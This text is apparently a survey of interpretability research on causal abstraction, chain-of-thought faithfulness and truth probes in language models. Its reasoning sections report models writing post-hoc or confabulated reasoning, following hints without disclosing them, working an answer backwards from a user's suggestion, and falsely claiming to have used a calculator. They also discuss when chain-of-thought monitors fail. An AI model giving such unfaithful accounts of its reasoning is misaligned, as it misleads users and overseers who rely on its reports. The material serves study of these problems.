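If the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight raises their sum from 1 to 5 and divides the increase equally between them, so the base activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction had carried x. But the information about x came from h₁ and reached the output through h₂, which is zero for every input, so no input could have produced these activations.

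Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". A direction in one layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers also argue that some methods for editing facts in language models may work this way, which would explain why an edit can succeed in weights that did not store the fact.

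Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the same small network has another description. If a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂, the output equals a − b + h₃, which is x − x + x for any normal input. In this description, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel, and swapping a alone breaks the cancellation. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either description.

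Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and found it implausible, because nearly every layer of a certain type between two communicating components would then contain such a cancelling pair. The choice hardly matters for controlling the output, but h₃ better explains how the network gets its answer from an ordinary input, since a − b is always zero on such inputs.

Wu and colleagues also object to the check that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions. The check removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, then repeats the swap to see whether the effect survives. For h₃, the direction everyone agrees is right, the repeated swap raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. For the suspicious direction, it raises the output more, to 2.6.

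However, these figures depend on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales it to length 1. They expect rescaling to make matters worse, but both swaps then give the full 5. The check cannot identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling, though a network with a single output may be an unfair test.

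The evidence from GPT-2 is also weaker than the small example suggests. Wu and colleagues point out that IIA for the suspicious layers was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. The swaps shifted the scores of the two names but almost never changed the answer. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any structure. They say they routinely get much higher values, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca.

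Allowing only swaps whose results some input could produce would rule out most swaps of a single variable, because changing one variable at a time usually creates a combination that no input produces. Swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, and copying c in network 2 leaves the switch on and the lamp off. In the three-unit network, it is more useful to check whether the effect runs through a unit that also varies on ordinary inputs (h₃) or one that doesn't (h₂).

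### Fitting any algorithm with a flexible map

The definition of causal abstraction requires an alignment map to be reversible, but not to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on complexity, a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of texts and digital images.
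- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own number, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map. Take a layer with just two numbers, one for B₁ and one to spare.

1. For the activations that input 17 produces, set both new numbers to 17, and do the same for every other input. Each new number then identifies the whole input, so B₁ can be worked out from the first one alone.
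2. Copying B₁ from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so the map is still free to connect it to any unused activations.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer with B₁ from input 42 and everything else from input 17.
4. Choose activations that no input produces and that make the network give this answer, and connect them to (42, 17).

Step 4 never runs out of activations, because activations are real numbers, which are uncountable, and there are only countably many inputs and swaps. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

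The map therefore contains the algorithm as a look-up table, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. As in the three-unit network, the swap succeeds by putting the network into a state that no input produces. With such a map, a sufficiently large version of network 2 would pass both the test for the world's order and the test for the reversed order.

A map that exists may still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, in which each object was a list of four numbers. They tested three algorithms:

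- compute B₁ and B₂, then compare them
- compute B₁, then get the answer from B₁ and the second pair in one step
- store the first object, then get the answer in one step

For each algorithm, they compared individual neurons, linear maps and a non-linear map made of a reversible neural network. With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, from which an observer could conclude that B₁ and B₂ are no longer separate there. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

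The most flexible map achieved an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks could not do the task, so the map must have learned much of it. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task, but both results depend on the freedom to choose a very flexible map. For the third algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, since the first object seemed recoverable from the activations.

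They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only variable recorded whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, task accuracy began to rise around training step 3,000, and the linear map's IIA rose with it. The most complex map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start.

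### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, more than one algorithm may pass a swap test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every possibility. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

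They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have several labels. For example, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true".

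Méloux and colleagues also wrote down two different formulas for XOR, then used interchange interventions to search every set of neurons for the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas reached an IIA of 100%, with a total of 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons.

In a larger set of experiments, networks with more neurons had more explanations.

| Neurons per layer | Median number of labelled circuits | Median number of perfect alignments |
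|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

These totals overstate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but if a network computes something twice, both are true. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so few different swaps could expose a wrong algorithm. Two different algorithms passed the swap test perfectly in the same network, which is more worrying. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

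Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a network. Classical mechanics, for instance, has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. The lack of a unique explanation is more of a problem if we want to know whether a network computes the cause or the effect first, because two explanations with equally good scores could imply opposite orders.

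### Simple maps and new inputs

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the construction in the proof. Sutter and colleagues agree that this is sensible if there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Their Pythia results seem to support the restriction, since the linear map improved as the model did. But they could not justify this formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, though small recurrent networks have some. Linearity is also not enough by itself, because the swap in the three-unit network was linear.

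Another response is to test the map on new inputs, for which a look-up table has no entries. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map's IIA was low. Such a test can therefore expose some of the maps that the theorem allows, but not all of them, since the maps for hierarchical equality worked on unseen inputs, even in random networks.

Generalization is central to Geiger and colleagues' reply. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They are willing to count this as implementation because the map gives full control over the network, but they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

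They illustrate this with a circuit that computes B₁ and then gets the final answer directly from all four objects, without computing B₂. We can still recover B₂, because the second pair matches exactly when B₁ and the answer agree. But imitating a change to B₁ alone requires rewriting the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, not just changing a value. If we allow that, the two-step algorithm fits the circuit but tells us little about what the circuit would do with a new kind of object. By contrast, if a child solves the task in two steps and can tell up from down, we should expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows as well.

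They add that the theorem's maps are hard to find in practice, and that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. The networks failed only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other two algorithms, Sutter and colleagues learned maps that worked well.

The same paper proposes that what an internal variable represents depends largely on its causal role. For activations to represent something, they must carry information about it, the network must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent it. By these criteria, neuron c in network 2 does not represent the switch for the purposes of the task, because the network never uses the neuron, even though a probe can decode the switch's state from it perfectly. Neuron e in network 1 does represent the lamp, and misrepresents it when the bulb is dead.

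This account rules out variables that can be read from a network's activations but don't affect its behavior. It cannot settle which map to use, since an unrestricted map can give almost any activations the required causal role. Geiger and colleagues also acknowledge that causal role alone is not enough to predict how a network will behave on new inputs or after more training.

### Assumptions, partial fits and error margins

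Several proposals from 2026 try to make claims about algorithms more precise. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to list the assumptions that connect a good score to a claim about the mechanism, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. One such assumption is that a swap does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a good score instead. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

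In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an algorithm fits the network. They connect two inputs if swapping activations between them, in both directions, has the result the algorithm predicts. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to compute (p and q) or r from examples of inputs and answers. Distributed alignment search found activations in the seventh layer that seemed to hold the answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "p and q" was true. Swapping these activations worked well between inputs in the same group but badly between inputs in different groups.

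This suggests that the activations held only r, not a noisy copy of the answer. If each of the three statements is true half the time, activations that held only r would score 0.81 when tested as if they held the answer, which is close to the observed value. Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the algorithm, repeated the procedure, and recovered the remaining steps.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks run the same algorithm when nobody has guessed what that algorithm is. The method changes parts of each network that do not matter for the task, producing variants that should still run the same algorithm. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's activations should be no more similar to its own variants' activations than to the other network's. In a test with six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list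 contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms based on sorting, but only 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. The method can therefore group networks by algorithm, but someone still has to work out what the algorithm is.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with chance. An IIA is an average over a sample of inputs and swaps, and its value depends on how the researcher chose them. For example, an algorithm may fit well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is 50%. Asiaee therefore requires researchers to declare both distributions in advance and to report a margin of error. For a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

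n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps. With a margin of two percentage points and a probability of 95%, that is 4,612.

This bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee provides wider margins that remain valid in that case, and a way to concentrate on suspected failures without biasing the average. A refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in experiments on handwritten digits and on GPT-2. But a certified score is only as informative as the alignment map used to compute it. The maps that fitted an algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models could also be certified.

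## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text amounts to a hypothesis that the network's algorithm derives the steps from the premises and the answer from the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) calls such text faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms the model uses. But a network could settle on an answer as soon as it has read the question, and then write steps that lead to it. The order would then be reversed, because the steps would come from the conclusion.

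Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is anachronistic, and the sentence describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The model writes that the battle took place in 1945, that the iPhone came out in 2007, and that the answer is therefore yes. The model could have done the computation behind this text in at least three different orders.

| Order of computation | Can a probe read the answer early? | Does changing the steps change the answer? |
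|---|---|---|
| Question → steps → answer | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Question → early answer → steps → final answer | Yes | Yes |
| Question → early answer → final answer, with the steps as a by-product | Yes | No |

An early probe cannot distinguish the last two, or even rule out the first, because the network may not use the information the probe detects.

### Reading the answer before the first step

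*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for early answers in five small models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions that required them to spot anachronisms, check conclusions about the order of objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, or judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything.

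For each task, they took 500 training questions and subtracted the average activations before a "no" from the average before a "yes". They used the resulting direction as a linear probe on 500 new questions and report its AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They randomized which option was A and which was B so that a preference for a letter could not help the probe.

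| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues note that the probe tends to be weaker where reasoning helps more, and infer that the models work out the logic answers as they write. But reasoning helped almost as much with sports, where the probe did well. The smallest Gemma model also had the lowest AUC of all on logical deduction, even though reasoning didn't help it there. Its answers may have been partly guesses, which no probe could predict.

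The probe's direction also need not stand for the answer as such. For anachronisms, it was associated with words like "impossible", so the network may simply have recognised something odd about the sentence. That is a sensible first step, and it could be upstream of both the explanation and the answer. (Whether an early answer of this kind counts as a belief is a separate question.)

To test whether the reasoning text affected the answers, Cox and colleagues replaced it in 50 correct responses for each combination. An ellipsis in place of the text changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the text. Lightly edited reasoning that implied the opposite answer without stating it changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms. The probe had been almost perfect on that task, so the text could still overturn an answer the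 models already had. On social acceptability, the same edit changed only 10% to 38% of answers, which is closer to what we would expect if the reasoning were a by-product.

### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues next tried to change the answers by steering, which here means adding the probe's direction to the activations at every position after the prompt. They aimed to push correct answers from yes to no or from no to yes. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, summarizes the result by saying that steering flipped the answer in over half of cases. This figure needs a comparison, because a model too disrupted to reason would guess, and guessing flips half of yes/no answers. As a control, Cox and colleagues added random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. These flipped up to about half of the answers. The probe's direction always flipped more,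 and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the text often went wrong in one of two ways:

- *Non-entailment*: the premises are true but do not support the conclusion. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement that limes are the cheapest implausible.
- *Confabulation*: the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

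In a sample of 200 texts, another language model labelled 40 as non-entailment, 47 as confabulation and 108 as both false and illogical.

Non-entailment suggests that steering can change the answer without changing the written reasoning that leads to it. But the researchers were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have biased the last word. Cox and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require stopping the steering before the final answer. Confabulation is better evidence that the answer came before the reasoning, because the researchers steered the model towards "plausible" before it wrote the false premise.

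### A cosine worked out from the answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a reversed calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model had to find cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as about 0.8, which does lead to 4. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the product 3.78.)

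The written reasoning and the network's computation have different graphs:

- *As written*: 23423 → cosine of 0.8 → multiply by 5 → 4
- *In the network*: suggested answer of 4, and the 5 it will be multiplied by → 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 → cosine of 0.8 → multiply by 5 → 4

Once 0.8 is in the text, the model may do the final step by multiplying it by 5 in the ordinary way, but it derived the 0.8 from the answer.

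Lindsey and colleagues obtained the second graph by replacing parts of the network with an approximation built from features, which are units that respond to recognisable things such as the number 5. They then checked the graph by suppressing features in the real model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the written value away from 0.8.

Changing the suggestion also distinguishes the two graphs. If the user had claimed to get 3, the cosine would be the same as before under the written order, but 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 under the reversed order. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the suggested number. In a second problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8. The attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

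A probe for the intermediate value could find 0.8 in both problems. In both, replacing the activations for 0.8 with those for 0.6 would probably make the model write 0.6 and continue from there. Someone with only these two results would conclude that the network follows the written order each time. But the problems differ earlier in the computation, in how the network got the 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about what they would find. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. In this example, the method could not explain why the model used the suggestion at all. Without a suggestion, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

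### Detecting the influence of a hint

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it, as Anthropic did in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the hint's influence in the activations instead. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already placed in the model's mouth, or a tag marking the correct choice. If the hint points to B, the main outcomes are:

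| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| B | B | Aligned |
| A | A | Resistant |

Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end with B and may argue for it equally well. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded texts that mentioned the expert or the tag, and trained non-linear probes on the rest. They compared the probes with a monitor, the small language model GPT-5-nano, which read each full text and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning beat the monitor, and probes applied before the first word did about as well as it did. Probes applied before the first word picked out motivated responses from all three kinds with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82.

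These scores do not show that the model has already chosen its answer. An unsure model is easier to sway, so a probe might predict motivated reasoning from uncertainty alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on. Such detectors may also transfer poorly to new data. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that detection of hint use transferred in mathematics but not in question answering.

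Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to read which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, the probes' accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, near chance (0.25) in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The model could still access the hint during the dip, since a transformer can look back at its prompt at any time. The later rise doesn't show that the model used the hint, because probes could also recover it when the model had resisted it.

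### Easy questions and hard ones

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, may depend more on what they write. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one, GPT-OSS 20B, the AUC was much lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had hardly more effect than the control.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers used a probe to read the answer, made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text had revealed an answer yet. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could read the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.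 For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text monitor's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

Even a confident early answer can change. In one question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that was right for Python 2. When the text later addressed version 3, both the text and the probe changed answers. Such reconsiderations were less than half as frequent in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout.

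Jo found a possible case of a wrong early answer with no hint. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, although the car has to be there. Nine of the ten recommendations to drive came after extended reasoning. Jo had another language model interpret the activations just before the recommendation. It output "walk" for five of the six tested responses that went on to recommend driving, but only 4 out of 23 times on unrelated text.

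Jo suggests that walking is the default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But if the reasoning had already changed the answer, a reading taken just before the word "drive" should have shown the new answer. The interpreter may have detected the association between short distances and walking rather than the upcoming answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model's reasoning settles its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. They kept only cases where reasoning clearly helped. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, after 13% to 23% of the text in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. They then changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics.

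| Numbers changed | Answers unchanged, edits up to the jump | Answers unchanged, edits after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the numbers in the text after the jump altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in concluding that this text has little or no effect on the answer. Part of the effect may occur because changing numbers can change an answer stated in the text. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly follows any explicit answer in it.

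Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in the reasoning Gemma-2-9B had written before a correct answer, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The new answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, which are more common on hard problems. Jia and Mu take the low figure for arithmetic to mean that the model ignores its written reasoning on easy tasks. But the model could also have corrected the altered step in the text it wrote next, in which case its answer still depended partly on written reasoning.

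### Steps that have to be written

Some problems take more successive operations than a transformer's layers can perform, so the model cannot work out the answer before it writes the steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that replacing the written steps with text that does not depend on them reduces any model's accuracy on the most strictly sequential tasks to what a fixed number of passes through the network can achieve. The networks that wrote down each state of a shuffle behaved much like this, since when the last written state was false, the next one was wrong too.

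The reasoning written for ordinary tests contains both necessary and unnecessary steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced the steps that seemed to contribute least with unrelated text. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another.

The same limit should apply to hints. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simple hints stated a wrong answer outright, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage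 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Models may therefore be able to work backwards from a suggested answer without saying so mainly when the calculation is short, like the single division Claude 3.5 Haiku used to get its cosine.

Models differ in how much they can calculate without writing out their reasoning. When a hint required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised Opus 4.8's accuracy in decoding it by at most 12 percentage points, but raised GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56. Models also tended to write out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that is unable to decode a hint from one that is less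 inclined to follow it after writing out its reasoning.

Dhoot and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning need to test each model separately. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness evaluations, but no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

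## Probes for what a model believes

Developers who cannot rely on a model's written reasoning could try to infer from its activations what the model takes to be true. A truth probe labels a statement true or false from the activations the statement produces. Probes can often predict a model's answer before the model writes its first step of reasoning. But a model may give an answer it does not take to be true, for example because a user suggested it, so a probe for beliefs has to do more than predict answers.

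### Four criteria for a belief

Philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Friedl and colleagues distinguish representational views, on which a belief is a certain kind of internal state, from dispositional views, which define belief by behaviour. The agent that averages sixteen stored numbers has no variable for the alarm, so it could have a belief about the alarm only on a dispositional view. Probes test for internal states, so using them to find beliefs requires a representational view.

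Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for such a state, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects the model should know about, the state matches the truth. (Elsewhere a model can have false beliefs.)
- *Coherence*: the values fit together logically. If a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1.
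- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state marks truth in every subject, so a probe trained on geography also works on medicine.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, so changing it changes what the model does.

Most truth-probe experiments measure accuracy first, and many go no further.

### Truth directions and negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built coherence into the training of the probe. They gave it pairs of opposite statements without revealing which was true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for a statement and p⁻ its output for the opposite, training lowers

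[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two outputs add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 1.13, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of only 0.01. But other properties besides truth can hold for a statement and not for its opposite. "Most people would agree with this" behaves in nearly the same way, so a probe's outputs can be perfectly coherent while tracking popular opinion instead of truth.

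In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements to find linear directions that separated true statements from false ones. These directions also worked on other sets of statements, including negated ones. When they changed activations along such a direction, the model treated false statements as true, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. Levinstein and Herrmann, however, found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed on statements with it.

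The probe's layer may explain part of this disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe at each layer on simple facts and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on the original facts. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on the negated facts was about 0, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

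A probe needs as much information to get an AUC of 0 as to get an AUC of 1. A simple explanation would be that the early layers represent whether the things mentioned belong together, before the network has processed "not".

| Statement | Do the places belong together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
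| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

A probe that reads the middle column gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong. This would be a case of substituted variables on the probe's side, since the probe detects association when the researcher wanted it to detect truth. Training accuracy could not reveal the mistake, because the two columns agree for every statement without "not".

Comparisons of numbers show a similar reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a "floor", the accuracy of a simple classifier that is given only the wording of the statements, not the model's activations. On most of the truth data sets the floor was close to chance, so the published probes were not just detecting phrasing. But when the simple classifier was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it got 0% right, presumably because it had learned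 that true statements put the larger number first, which is always wrong for "smaller than".

The published probe for Llama-2-13B had an accuracy of 7% in this test, and the one for the larger Llama-2-70B had 55%. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the probes transfer substantially better than a rule based on wording alone. That conclusion is generous for these two probes, because the 13B probe is wrong 93% of the time and so has learned something very close to the wording rule, while the 70B probe is hardly better than guessing.

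The difference between the two Llama models fits a suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success on negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. The paper tested this by training four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to negated versions, in Llama models of increasing ability. It counted any AUC above 0.5 as successful generalization. This is a weak standard for identifying a belief, since a probe that reads a coherent belief should do about as well on negated statements as on affirmative ones.

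### From one data set to another

Accurate probes have been easier to find than probes that work across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on seven data sets. Probes trained on one task failed on others, and training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. Combining the probe directions from other tasks did not produce the best direction for a new task either.

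*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an extreme case of probes failing to transfer between datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

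*The Confidence Manifold* calls this a failure "of orientation, not of absence", meaning that the model represents correctness in both cases but along different directions. The scores also fit a less favourable explanation. A direction unrelated to correctness would score around 0.5, so a score of 0.18 suggests that the first probe detects something that tends to accompany wrong answers in HaluEval. The 0.99 score may not reflect correctness either, because a language model wrote HaluEval's false answers and a probe could detect their style. Measuring how well wording alone predicts the labels would help to settle this.

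Here, training on several data sets together did help. For Mistral-7B, it raised the AUC on two other sets by 42 and 33 percentage points, and for Qwen2-7B by 31 and 28. The older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points. This conflicts with the result on task mixtures, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a probe can improve a lot and still perform much worse than one trained on the task itself. The averages in *The Confidence Manifold* also leave out HaluEval, the hardest case. Neither result gives much reason to think that these models represent truth in one uniform way.

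### Control tasks and tests of use

A probe's accuracy can also come from what the probe itself learned in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a network's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be a 7. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing which label goes with each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that some popular probes had low selectivity because they were flexible enough to memorize the random labels.

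Control tasks test the probe's capacity, and wording floors test whether the text alone reveals the answer. A probe can pass both and still read something the network never uses, as may have happened when probes found force with an R² of 0.9 in a network that tracked ellipses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested use directly by removing the information a linear probe could read about a grammatical property and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it hurt word prediction.

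### A fact and its usual evidence

None of these checks helps when the network represents and uses two things that nearly always agree, and the researcher wants only one of them. Suppose a language model handles customer service for a shop, and a researcher wants to read from its activations whether a parcel has arrived. The courier's app shows this correctly in 980 of 1,000 training cases. The network represents what the app shows, and a probe can read this perfectly. The network also represents whether the parcel has arrived, which it infers from the whole conversation, and a probe can read this with a 3% error rate.

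| Probe | Right when app and fact agree (980) | Right when they disagree (20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the app's message | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Reads whether the parcel arrived | about 951 | about 19 | 97% |

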